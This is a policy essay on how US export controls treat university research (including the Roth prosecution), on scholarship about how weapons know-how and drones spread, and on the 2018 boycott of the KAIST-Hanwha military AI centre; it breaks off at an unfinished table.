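Two sets of American regulations contain the exemption. The Commerce Department administers the dual-use rules, which cover technology with both civil and military uses. Their test for the exemption is in section 734.8 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on the US Munitions List. Their test is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022).

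| Element | Dual-use rules | Arms rules |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Research in science, engineering or mathematics | Basic and applied research in science and engineering |
| Place | No limit | Accredited universities and colleges in the United States |
| Publication | Researchers ordinarily publish such results, and intend to publish these | Researchers ordinarily publish such results |
| Company restrictions | None, apart from narrow reviews before publication | None on publishing the project's results |
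| Government restrictions | Researchers must have satisfied them and be free to publish | Specific controls on access or release end the exemption for US-funded work |

The dual-use rules give more detail about which reviews a company can carry out without ending the exemption. It can delay a paper temporarily to protect a patent, and it can check that the researchers have not accidentally revealed confidential information it gave them. If the researchers accept any wider restriction, the results lose the exemption until the restriction ends. A general reminder in a contract that export law exists does not affect the exemption.

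Sensitive results can still fall outside export control. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the Commerce Department answered a researcher who wanted to send a foreign journal a paper on a subject that needed a licence for every country except Canada. The researcher needed no licence, because publication would make the results public.

The arms rules are less clear on this point because they place the exemption inside their definition of "public domain", which means information that is already published. Export officers at American universities commonly read this as exempting research results, according to their association, AUECO. But the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that results may not count as public until they are published or the government has approved their release.

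### Deemed exports and what a company brings

Under the dual-use rules, anyone who releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. It can happen through a conversation or by letting a visitor see how equipment works. The rule also covers source code, the form of a program that people read and edit, but not object code, the form that a computer runs. A foreign student may therefore be able to use a program but not read its source code.

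A similar rule applies abroad. If a university in Singapore shows controlled American technology to a Pakistani researcher, American law usually treats this as a re-export to Pakistan. Whether the re-export needs a licence depends on the technology and the country.

The exemption removes most export-control requirements for ordinary research. A professor whose project qualifies can discuss the results with any student without asking about citizenship. The dual-use rules also exempt teaching from the university's course catalogue.

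The exemption covers only technology that arises during the research or results from it, not controlled technology that a company supplies so that the research can take place. The exemption exists because results that will soon be published are hardly worth controlling, but a company's unpublished designs are still secret. If those designs became exempt on reaching a campus, a company could get around export controls by passing them through a university.

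Berkeley Lab tells its researchers that the exemption covers only technical data, not equipment, and that they lose it if they accept limits on the citizenship of the research team. A cautious company that insists on an all-American team can therefore bring the whole project under export control.

### Four decisions at a hypothetical centre

Suppose an American arms company pays for a centre at an American university. The centre publishes an algorithm for tracking vehicles in video. The company supplies sensor data under a confidentiality clause and can delete passages from papers before publication. The centre also trains a foreign doctoral student to operate and test the company's military targeting camera.

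Once the centre publishes the algorithm, the dual-use rules no longer cover it, and foreigners can read it anywhere. Before publication, the student can see drafts and unfinished code without a licence check only if the project already qualifies as fundamental research, and the deletion clause puts that status in doubt.

Sensor data that was under export control before it reached the university remains controlled there. The confidentiality clause does not show whether the data is controlled, since companies also keep plenty of uncontrolled data secret. Figures on how the sensor performs or is built would probably be controlled technology, and would come under the arms rules if the sensor was military. Plain recordings of traffic might not count as technology. Keeping the data confidential does not remove the algorithm's exemption, because the company is allowed to check that a paper does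 not reveal information it supplied.

A company that partners with a university can safely ask for the right to remove its own data from a paper or to delay publication briefly for a patent. But if it has a general right to delete passages, the researchers are no longer free to publish, and the university loses the exemption for open research by accepting the clause, even if the company never uses it. Before sharing an algorithm with a foreign student, the university must then check whether the control lists cover it for that student's country, though much unlisted technology still needs no licence. Bans on publication under the British model contracts carry the same risk.

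Training a foreign student to handle a controlled item needs a licence from the State Department. The arms rules treat helping foreigners design, develop, test or use military equipment as a "defence service", whether in the United States or abroad. A promise to publish makes no difference, because the student is learning to handle the item rather than only hearing about research results.

Moving the centre to Singapore would make it harder to qualify for the exemptions for fundamental research. The arms rules exempt this research only at institutions in the United States. The dual-use exemption has no such limit, but sending the company's data to the centre would be an ordinary export. The dual-use rules could also cover the centre's own technology if it were mixed with controlled American technology, generally when the American share is worth more than 25 per cent, with stricter limits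 for some military items and destinations. Other countries have their own rules, and Australia wrote an exemption for fundamental research into its law in 2024.

### The Roth case

J. Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville and an expert on plasma, or electrically charged gas. He owned a minority share in Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a local company that his former student Daniel Sherman helped run. In 2004 the company won a US Air Force contract to design plasma actuators, devices that could steer a small military drone by changing the airflow over its surfaces. A second contract paid for tests. The university did part of the work as a subcontractor, and Roth signed the subcontract, which acknowledged that export controls applied.

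Roth wanted two graduate students on the project: Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese national. Sherman objected to Dai, so they agreed that Bonds would work on the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. The separation soon broke down. By about July 2005 the company had told Bonds to send Dai his weekly reports, and Roth agreed, according to the prosecutors' account of the case, *Government's Trial Brief*, by Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie. That autumn the company installed a Force Stand in the university laboratory to measure the small forces the actuators produced. Dai used it routinely, and an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, received a detailed explanation of how it worked.

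In the spring of 2006 Roth proposed that Nourgostar should replace Dai. The company refused, and Roth took the matter to the university. Its export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, concluded that the project was controlled and warned Roth not to take anything from it on his upcoming trip to China. Roth took a weekly report on paper, other reports on a memory drive, and a laptop with a related proposal that contained controlled information from Boeing. In China, he had Dai send a draft paper with project data to a Chinese professor's email address. Customs officers who inspected Roth on his way home found the weekly report and a copy of Witherspoon's warning.

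In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 illegal exports. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, according to the Justice Department.

Roth had told Witherspoon that the project was military but that its subject was already in the public domain. The exemption probably could not have protected him, because the contract barred foreign nationals from the work, and research funded by the US government loses the exemption when access is restricted in this way. The Sixth Circuit did not have to decide the point in *United States v. Roth* (5 January 2011) and dealt with narrower arguments.

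Roth argued that the data and the Force Stand were not military items, because the project planned to test the actuators on a commercially available aircraft first and he had left before anyone fitted them to any aircraft. The court ruled that the arms rules applied from the start, because they cover information needed for design and development as well as production, and the project's final aim was a military drone. A joint centre's laboratory prototype can therefore come under arms control years before a weapon exists.

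Roth also argued that he could be guilty only if he knew that the items were on the Munitions List. At least one other appeal court appeared to have taken this view, but the Sixth Circuit required only that a defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, and the warnings made that easy to show. Roth had never opened the proposal on his laptop, but a jury could infer from his discussions with Sherman that he knew what it contained. He took the question of knowledge to the Supreme Court without success.

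The case established more about the law than about the spread of weapons. Nobody opened the electronic files in China, and the judges did not describe any Chinese or Iranian device that came out of the project. If Bucy's task force was right about training, Dai's months of testing and improving actuators transferred more technology than anything in Roth's luggage.

### Whether the exemption is worth its risks

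Supporters of the exemption can rely on the Corson panel's finding that universities leaked little, and on the benefits of attracting able people from abroad. They can also argue that excluding a foreign student from a project that will publish its results may delay rivals by only a few months, and that without the exemption a university would have to check the nationality of everyone at a seminar against control lists that few professors understand. In 1982 the Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies ran to about 700 pages, and part of it was classified, so some of the people who had to follow it could not read all of it. The Roth case suggests that the government can still prosecute serious breaches without policing everyone else, provided that the researchers have accepted restrictions.

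Critics can point to the panel's own concern about long stays on research projects. The exemption depends on whether researchers are free to publish, but much of what a student learns from an engineer never appears in a paper. In law, the controlled know-how that a company's engineer brings to the centre stays controlled, while the know-how that the engineer and the student develop together is free of control. After three years, neither could reliably tell the two apart, and an inspector would be even less able to. The rule is easiest to apply to documents, but Bucy's task force thought close contact transferred technology more effectively than documents did.

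The evidence for the exemption is also old and concerns mainly the Soviet Union. Since then universities have moved closer to business. In *Regulating the Academic "Marketplace of Ideas"* (2015), the historian John Krige described commercialisation and national security regulation as two revolutions changing American research at the same time. Both can reduce the research that the exemption protects, because companies want secrecy and governments want to control access. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal to match security measures to the risk of specific research and to identify more clearly which information needs protection. Since 2020 American officials have tried to narrow the exemption, although Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) still described NSDD-189 as current.

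The case for leaving published results uncontrolled is strong, and the critics' best points do not weaken it because they concern the training that accompanies the research, in which a company's engineers work beside foreign students for years. Nobody has measured how much middle powers have gained from this training, so it is hard to tell whether the benefits of tighter rules on it would outweigh the loss of students and discoveries.

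## What scholars found about how weapons know-how travels, 1995 to 2026

Scholars who study the spread of weapons have mostly asked how long a country takes to build a weapon once it has the design, and have seldom looked at universities. Their findings help to judge what a company's engineers add when they work on a foreign campus.

### Knowledge that designers cannot write down

In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the atomic bomb that the United States would test a month later. Soviet designers, who included some of the best physicists in Europe, set out to copy it. Stalin gave the work top priority, but the copy was not ready for four years, and the Americans had built their own bomb in slightly less time. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Britain also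 tried to copy the bomb, with help from scientists who had worked on it, but took longer than the Americans and produced a significantly different design.

The Edinburgh researchers MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. This differs from explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in a document or computer file, according to the definition that Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* takes from them. They concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly "uninvent" the bomb, and a later government would have to reinvent much of it.

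The Americans had themselves underestimated the practical work. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for six theoretical physicists, 12 experimentalists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff was about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The physicists knew roughly how a bomb would work, but they had to learn how to cast plutonium, mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles, and fire dozens of detonators at almost the same instant.

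Weapons designers still needed experience after they had computers. By the late 1980s American designers used programs with up to a million lines of code, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even the best programs left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual force of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced designers, and many of them were retiring.

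The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four years also include the enormous job of producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists about a dozen things a state needs for a bomb, from nuclear material to a test site, and a shortage of any of them could cause a delay. Mackenzie and Spinardi also accepted that a government willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, as South Africa did to some extent. Tacit knowledge probably affects how good a weapon is and how long it takes to build more than whether a determined state can build one.

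Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a joint centre passes on the most know-how when company engineers and local researchers test things together. Trained models complicate the theory because they contain patterns that no engineer wrote down. Anyone who copies a model gets some of the results of experience without having the experience, but does not get the judgement needed to repair the model. That judgement also fades without practice, so a centre that closes after one five-year grant may leave little behind unless somebody else employs its staff.

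### Money and organisation

A country can own a weapon, or know how to build it, and still fail to use it well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz studied this problem in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He called a military's ability to take up an innovation its adoption capacity, which depends on whether it has the money and can make the organisational changes that the new technology requires.

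Horowitz measured how much money an innovation requires by its cost per unit and by whether civilian firms already made the underlying technology. Organisational change is harder to measure, but he expected it to be easier for a force that defined its main task broadly, spent on experiments and was too young to have fixed habits. Rich established powers should do best with innovations that cost a lot but fit existing habits. Cheap innovations that require a new way of fighting should favour newcomers, who have less to give up. If an innovation requires both a lot of money and a lot of organisational change, few states will adopt it, and the rest will look for allies or for some way to counter it.

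Aircraft carriers fit the last pattern, since only a few navies both paid for the ships and learned to fight from them. Horowitz used suicide bombing as his example of a cheap innovation that demands organisational change, and argued that long-established armed groups such as the Provisional IRA found it hard to adopt. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, disputed this in 2014 and gave more weight to groups' tactical incentives. Horowitz answered, and they replied in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). Their disagreement points to a general difficulty with the theory, because an army that has not adopted an innovation may have been unable to change or may have seen no reason to.

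Horowitz's theory implies that a university centre has a modest role in helping armed forces adopt AI. Recognition software is already cheap and civilian firms make the chips, so the centre does not save the armed forces much money. Professors cannot reorganise an army, but they can help if officers work at the centre, take prototypes on exercises and have the authority to change training afterwards. A country whose army resists change should therefore get only demonstrations, even from an excellent laboratory, while a country with ordinary algorithms may get a working system if its units are free to experiment.

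### A forecast about drones

Around 2012 to 2016, many scholars expected armed drones to spread quickly because they looked cheap and easy to build. Andrea and Mauro Gilli disagreed in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016), arguing that advanced drones were very difficult to design and manufacture, and that armed forces also needed trained people and infrastructure to use them. They tested the argument on loitering munitions (drones that circle before diving on a target), surveillance drones and autonomous combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

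Gilli and Gilli also argued in The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) that existing drones were vulnerable to rifle fire and off-the-shelf software, so even states that had them would gain little. In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (2018), they applied the same reasoning to a Chinese stealth drone shown at Zhuhai. Such an aircraft works as part of a network of satellites, ships, ground stations and skilled staff, and the network performs only as well as its weakest part. They also doubted that Iran had copied more than the frame of an American Sentinel drone that crashed there, because the Iranian model lacked even landing gear.

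By 2019 Andrea and Mauro Gilli thought events had proved them right. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". Eighteen months later Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian air defences and armour, and since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have used drones on a scale few people had expected.

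Their argument held up best for the most advanced aircraft, since few states can build a stealth drone that can survive modern air defences. It failed for cheap drones because it assumed that a useful drone needed an expensive support network, whereas Ukrainian units built much of their networks from commercial radios, tablets and volunteer-written software. The Gillis were right that simple countermeasures would work, and jamming is a large part of the reason armies now want drones that can work without a radio link.

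In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022), the Gilli brothers and three co-authors later made a different claim, that drones had not changed the old contest between hiding and finding in air warfare. That may be true, but a technology can spread widely without being revolutionary, so the claim does not support the 2016 forecast.

### Why advanced weapons became harder to copy

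The brothers' most influential argument, made in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), is that advanced weapons in general have become so complex that latecomers gain less from copying them. Economists have long written about an "advantage of backwardness", in which a latecomer saves time and money by copying what others invented. Gilli and Gilli argued that complexity has shrunk this advantage. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million.

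The number of pairs of components that might interfere with each other grows much faster than the number of components. A system with 300 components has about 45,000 possible pairs, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, so the real number of problems is much smaller, but nobody can list those problems in advance.

Gilli and Gilli argue that complexity makes weapons harder to copy in two ways. One is that the copier needs more absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test sites, skilled workers and past experience that let a country use foreign knowledge. A century ago, civilian industry supplied most of this. Rolls-Royce, for example, was delivering a good aircraft engine within a year of starting to make them. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, need skills and equipment that have almost no civilian use, and three slightly raised screw heads can spoil an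 aircraft's stealth.

Weapons know-how has also become harder to transfer. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so any one who defected would take only a fragment of what the team knew. Even the original maker can lose the knowledge. The United States took ten years and spent more than $90 million to remake Fogbank, a material for old nuclear warheads. Its attempts failed repeatedly because the records were thin and most of the experts had left.

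One of the brothers' examples suggests that foreign companies can help a country use what its spies have learned. Soviet spies obtained information on the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied better machines and controls, which helped the Soviet Union make such propellers.

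### The battleship and the stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli tested the theory by comparing two attempts to catch up. In 1906 Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought, which was faster than its rivals and had two to three times the firepower of earlier battleships. Germany had only a little over a decade of experience building modern warships, and its navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, had held back research on turbines and resisted bigger ships because of their cost. Germany still matched the Dreadnought in three to five years, partly because the steelmaker Krupp could apply its existing knowledge to armour. At the battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit, compared with 2.45 per cent of British shells.

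China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with extensive access to foreign technology. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth aircraft. China also obtained the wreck of an American F-117, Israeli advice on earlier fighters and a Russian licence to build the Su-27. It spent about $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015, but the J-20 still had underpowered engines when it entered service in 2017. Its intended engine had exploded in a ground test in 2015. The engines in China's copy of the Su-27 at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the Russian original.

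The comparison is good evidence that stolen designs are not enough, because China had much better access than Germany and still took longer. It is weaker evidence that complexity alone explains why China took longer, because Germany already had some of the world's best steel and chemical firms, while China's aircraft industry had mainly built Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the evidence on the J-20 came from anonymous sources and press reports. The brothers put China's cost saving at only 14 to 20 per cent, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 per cent.

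China has since built J-20s in large numbers and fitted them with Chinese engines. Some commentators now argue that China has caught up with the West or passed it. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* makes this case, but it opens with a Pakistani officer's boast about aircraft his side had shot down, which is poor evidence. Still, the J-20's progress suggests that the brothers described a long delay rather than a permanent barrier. They had allowed for this, writing that China was not destined to fail but could not catch up cheaply or fast.

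Japan is closer to the position of a middle power with a corporate partner. It led the world in many high technologies in the 1980s, and it had money, skilled engineers, a willing foreign partner and decades of experience working with American arms companies. Yet its F-2 fighter, developed from the American F-16, was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much. If the theory holds for AI, a joint centre can build the general part of a country's absorptive capacity, such as trained people and laboratories, without giving it the specific experience of turning parts into a weapon.

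### The reply and the objections

Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the Gillis' article in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the journal International Security that includes the Gillis' reply. The brothers had quoted Horowitz among scholars who thought military technology was easy to copy, but his theory is closer to theirs than that implies. All three scholars deny that owning a design gives a country the capability. Horowitz expects most of the difficulty to arise in the armed forces that have to use an innovation, while the Gillis expect it to arise first in the companies that have to build the weapon, although their 2016 article covered both.

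Andrea Gilli told Gady that most of the criticism came from political scientists, and that engineers, physicists and defence managers largely agreed with the article. The most common objection was that a government with enough political will would succeed. Mauro Gilli answered that China had worked on the relevant type of engine since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion in a decade, but its best engines still exploded in tests. Andrea Gilli said that 3D printing might help reproduce some components but not whole engines or radars, and that the copier would still have to make the parts work together.

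A more serious limit for middle powers is that the brothers ask whether a country can match the best weapon in the world. Morocco or Pakistan does not need to match the F-22 to change the balance with a neighbour. A drone that reliably finds a parked truck may be enough, and the theory gives less reason to think such a drone is hard to copy.

### Offsets, or how an arms sale can pay for a laboratory

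Companies often share some of their know-how, though it is valuable and hard to copy, because a buyer demands it. An offset is investment, work or training that an arms seller promises the buyer's country as part of a sale. It can be direct, such as making parts for the aircraft being sold, or indirect, such as paying for an unrelated factory or a university laboratory. The World Trade Organization's agreement on government purchasing bars its parties from demanding offsets, but they can exempt defence.

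Governments usually count offsets in credits rather than money spent, and they can multiply the credits for the kinds of investment they most want to attract. Suppose a country buys aircraft for $1 billion and requires offset credits worth half the price. The seller earns $400 million in credits by ordering $400 million of parts from local factories. If the government counts university research at five times its cost, a $20 million laboratory earns the remaining $100 million. The seller has then spent $420 million to meet a $500 million obligation, and may have added some of that spending to the price of the aircraft. Research can therefore be the cheapest way for a company to earn credits, and an official offset figure is a poor measure of how much know-how arrives.

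Saab's sale of Gripen fighters to Brazil is among the best-known recent examples of a seller transferring know-how as part of an arms deal. Brazil chose the aircraft in December 2013 and signed a contract for 36 the next year. Saab agreed to train more than 350 Brazilian engineers and technicians, mainly on the job in Sweden. In November 2016 Saab and Embraer opened a design and development centre at Embraer's plant in Gavião Peixoto, where returning engineers continued the work. Brazil's air force put its first Gripens into service in December 2022, and Embraer opened an assembly line in 2023.

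The aircraft reached the fielded stage, and the training resembled the close, years-long relationship that Bucy's task force had ranked most effective. Brazil also had an employer ready for the engineers, as it had when graduates of its aeronautical institute helped found Embraer. It is hard to say how much Brazil gained, because Embraer had been designing aircraft for decades.

The role of universities is less clear. In 2011 Saab set up a Swedish-Brazilian research and innovation centre in São Bernardo do Campo to connect companies with universities in the two countries. That was three years before the contract, so the centre looks more like part of the sales campaign than an obligation under the sale. The sale paid for engineers to learn by working in Saab's own design teams, but the case does not show that offset money paid for campus research on targeting-relevant AI. When a company has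 a laboratory in a country that buys its weapons, the sale may not have paid for it.

### What sellers supply with their drones

Offset contracts are often secret, so scholars have had to look for patterns in public information. *Diplomatic Drones?* (2026), by the political scientists Michael Boyle and Wojtek Wolfe and summarised in India's World, does this for drones. It covers 275 military drone sales and transfers by the United States, Israel, China, Türkiye and Iran between 2001 and 2023, about 94 per cent of the 294 that SIPRI recorded worldwide. For each one, Boyle and Wolfe checked whether the seller also supplied radar, manned aircraft, electronic warfare equipment (such as jammers) or counter-drone systems at the same time or within three years. They also looked for agreements on training, joint operations and joint investment.

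| Seller | Drone deals | Followed by electronic warfare equipment | Followed by counter-drone systems | Accompanied by joint investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 101 | 30% | half or fewer | 36% |
| United States | 82 | 43% | half or fewer | 2% |
| Türkiye | 42 | 83% | 100% | 38% |
| China | 39 | 51% | about 85% | 15% |
| Iran | 11 | 36% | half or fewer | 36% |

Boyle and Wolfe sorted the sellers into three types that SIPRI had proposed decades earlier. They describe Türkiye, China and to a lesser extent Iran as hegemonic exporters, which use sales to gain influence over buyers. They class Israel as an industrial exporter, which mainly wants business, and the United States as a restrictive one, which sells mostly to allies. The data only partly fit these types, because joint investment is supposed to mark the industrial type, but Türkiye had a slightly higher rate of it than Israel.

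Joint investment is the most relevant category for joint centres because it covers ventures with the buyer's government or defence industry. It accompanied 64 of the 275 deals, and Israel accounted for 36 of those. Training was rarer. Türkiye agreed to it in about 24 per cent of its deals, the highest rate, and the United States and Israel in about 2 per cent each. These figures suggest that the countries whose companies later appeared on campuses in Pakistan and Morocco were already unusually willing to share production.

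The data have several weaknesses. The yes-or-no coding counts a small workshop the same as a large factory. The same follow-up sale can be counted after each of several drone deals with one buyer. Boyle and Wolfe looked for cooperation agreements by searching news databases, so they probably missed those that nobody announced. They ran 35 statistical models to test whether particular sellers favoured particular extras. Eight gave significant results, compared with about two expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. They do not claim that drone sales caused the later deals. To check whether existing ties explained both the drone sales and the later deals, they used a list of defence agreements that ends in 2010, before much of the Turkish and Chinese trade.

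The dataset also leaves out small drones, commercial drones and loitering munitions, the kinds that cheap AI has affected most, and it has no category for universities. Counts also differ on which country sells the most. In *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports*, Tank, Funaiole and colleagues (2025) report figures from a Washington think tank that put Türkiye first and Israel fifth, whereas Israel leads in the 275 deals.

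Boyle and Wolfe describe how sellers limit their risks. Turkish officials have said that exported drones carry GPS trackers and a "kill switch", which would let Türkiye disable a drone that a buyer used against Turkish interests. Buyers also depend on Turkish firms for compatible munitions and software updates. A company has no such control over an engineer it has trained, so a seller that wants lasting influence has good reason to offer finished drones and maintenance more freely than design skills.

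### Open software or complex weapon

Scholars disagree most about AI. Cai and Zhang (2025), in *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI*, argue that it spreads differently from earlier military technology, for four reasons. The same methods serve many military tasks, from recognising targets to processing radar signals. Civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Models depend on data, so a country with useful local data has something to contribute. Cai and Zhang conclude that smaller states can enter the field faster and more cheaply than they could with nuclear or precision-guided weapons.

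Horowitz's current view is compatible with part of this. ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview with him and the journalist Shashank Joshi, discusses AI as a general-purpose technology that affects national power through the economy as well as through weapons. But by his own theory, when armed forces can easily get such a technology, the hard part becomes adopting it.

Gilli and Gilli expected the opposite of Cai and Zhang. They wrote that states would have to invest in many disciplines and learn by trial and error to put AI into weapons. They also wrote that autonomy would make copying even harder because it adds software. In their 2018 essay, they quoted an error rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35's software would contain about 33,000 defects to find and fix.

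Each side relies on a weak example. Cai and Zhang open with Azerbaijan's victory in 2020, but Azerbaijan bought finished drones from Türkiye and Israel. The sale gave it a capability but not the knowledge to build drones itself, as Bucy's task force would have expected. The Gillis reasoned from fighter aircraft, which run software that people write line by line. A detector learns from examples, so its failures come mainly from the data and from conditions its makers did not foresee. The brothers also thought in 2019 that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition in design. AI now writes much software, so their argument applies better to flight tests and manufacturing than to code.

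Cai and Zhang's point about data partly supports the Gillis. If a country needs local data to absorb military AI, a state that has no recordings from its own terrain, or nobody to label them, faces an entry barrier. That barrier is probably much cheaper to overcome than a lack of the precision machinery needed to make jet engines.

The dispute is about how much of a weapon's value comes from the parts that are easy to copy. The strongest evidence for the software view is the performance of the cheap guidance modules in Ukraine that Steckler describes. The strongest evidence for the other view is that enemies adapt within weeks, so a copied detector gets worse unless somebody can retrain and retest it. The software view is now more convincing for narrow functions on cheap drones, but the Gillis remain more convincing on aircraft that have to survive modern air defences and choose among targets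 with little human help.

The value of a joint centre depends on which view is right. If AI spreads as easily as open software, a recipient can download open models and read the papers, and a foreign company's laboratory adds little that a government could usefully block. If AI is as hard to copy as a stealth fighter, the laboratory could matter a great deal, but only if the company shares far more than it usually wants to. Joint centres should make the most difference where the methods are public but few people can test and repair them. A researcher could check this by seeing whether the local team can fix a target detector without the company's help when an enemy changes its camouflage.

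## The KAIST and Hanwha centre and the researchers' boycott, 2018 to 2026

On 20 February 2018, Hanwha Systems, the defence electronics company of the Hanwha conglomerate, and KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university, opened the joint Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence. Both partners were Korean, so the work could begin without any transfer of knowledge from abroad. Six weeks after the opening, more than 50 AI researchers in 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST.

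### What the centre set out to do

*Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* (Jun, 2018) reports that 25 KAIST researchers would take part and that Hanwha would send its own staff as each subject required. A company official listed four projects: a command system, a navigation algorithm for an unmanned submarine, a system for training aircrew, and a technique for tracking objects. Hanwha hoped to finish them by the end of the year. This deadline was very short, so the company may have wanted only modest results or already started work. Its chief executive, Chang Si-kweon, also hoped the centre would help Hanwha compete in global markets.

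Jun's article then described AI weapons in general as ones that find and destroy targets without human control, and gave self-steering missiles and armed quadcopters as examples. Some foreign reporters mistook these for the centre's own projects. Meyer (2018), in *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*, wrote that the partners aimed to produce software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of 2018. The boycotters' closing press release made a similar mistake. Only the submarine was on Hanwha's list, and the company had mentioned its navigation, not its weapons.

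The researchers still had reason to worry. Park reports in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that the partners' own press release had presented the centre as joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms, and that Chang had spoken of combining AI with existing weapons systems. Object tracking is also relevant to targeting, whatever its other uses.

### The boycott

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organised the boycott. *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (Walsh, Williams and colleagues, 2018) announced that its signatories would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its research until Shin promised that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known people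 in the field. Nobody at a South Korean university signed, and neither did anyone in Israel or Türkiye, two other middle powers that export armed drones.

The signatories also objected to Hanwha. Norway had excluded Hanwha from its state pension fund because the group made cluster munitions. More than 100 countries have agreed to ban these weapons, but South Korea has not. A Hanwha Systems spokesman replied that a different company in the group made the munitions.

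Shin wrote to the signatories that KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. On 5 April, the day after the boycott became public, the university said it would continue working with Hanwha and would not stop its defence research. Park reported that KAIST had removed news of the opening ceremony from its website and now described Hanwha Systems as an IT firm.

Walsh still had some questions at first. On 9 April the researchers, by then 56, ended the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018).

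### What the president's promise allowed

Shin made several promises, and the wording varied. He said that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) quotes another promise, that the centre's activities "do not target individual attacks". This phrase is unclear, but may mean that the centre was not working on attacks against particular people.

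Neither Shin nor the open letter defined "meaningful human control", and countries discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations had not agreed on a definition either. A strict reading requires a person to approve each attack and be able to stop it, while a loose reading only requires a person to choose the target or the area before launch. Suppose Hanwha put the centre's object tracker into a drone. An operator marks a truck on a screen, the radio link fails, and the drone follows the truck and dives. This satisfies the loose reading because the operator chose the truck. But nobody could call off the attack if a bus full of civilians then stopped beside the truck, so the strict reading would rule the drone out.

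The promise also covered only KAIST's own actions. After the protest, the university said the centre would focus on command and control, navigation for large unmanned undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and the tracking and recognition of objects (Taipei Times, 2018). Hanwha had announced the same four projects in February, so the boycott removed none of them. KAIST could develop an unarmed tracker, and Hanwha could connect it to a munition in its own factory, without KAIST breaking its promise. The contract might have given the university a say in how Hanwha used the results, but neither partner seems to have published it. The boycott's organisers announced no inspection or later review.

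The signatories had asked for little more than this. Walsh told Times Higher Education that AI had legitimate military uses, such as clearing minefields, but he objected to machines deciding who lives or dies. The boycott therefore targeted one kind of weapon, not military research at universities. It quickly won a public commitment from a major university, but the commitment was easy to keep because Shin could give it without cancelling anything.

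In 2024 the KAIST law professor Jeon Woo-jeong published an article on how hard it is to enforce rules for military AI through technical measures, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Military AI Concerns' Professor Jeon Woo-jeong of KAIST*.

### What the centre produced

There is little public evidence of what the centre did next. Hanwha Systems (2024) lists the centre's founding as a company milestone for 2018 but attributes no product to it. Neither partner seems to have announced whether the four projects met their deadline, and no prototype from the centre is well documented. The centre therefore counts as staffed, provided the 25 researchers started work as planned, though it may have achieved more in private.

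Hanwha's later work covers three of the four fields, so it is tempting to credit the centre.

| Project announced in 2018 | Hanwha's later work in the same field | Stage reached by that work | KAIST's known role |
|---|---|---|---|
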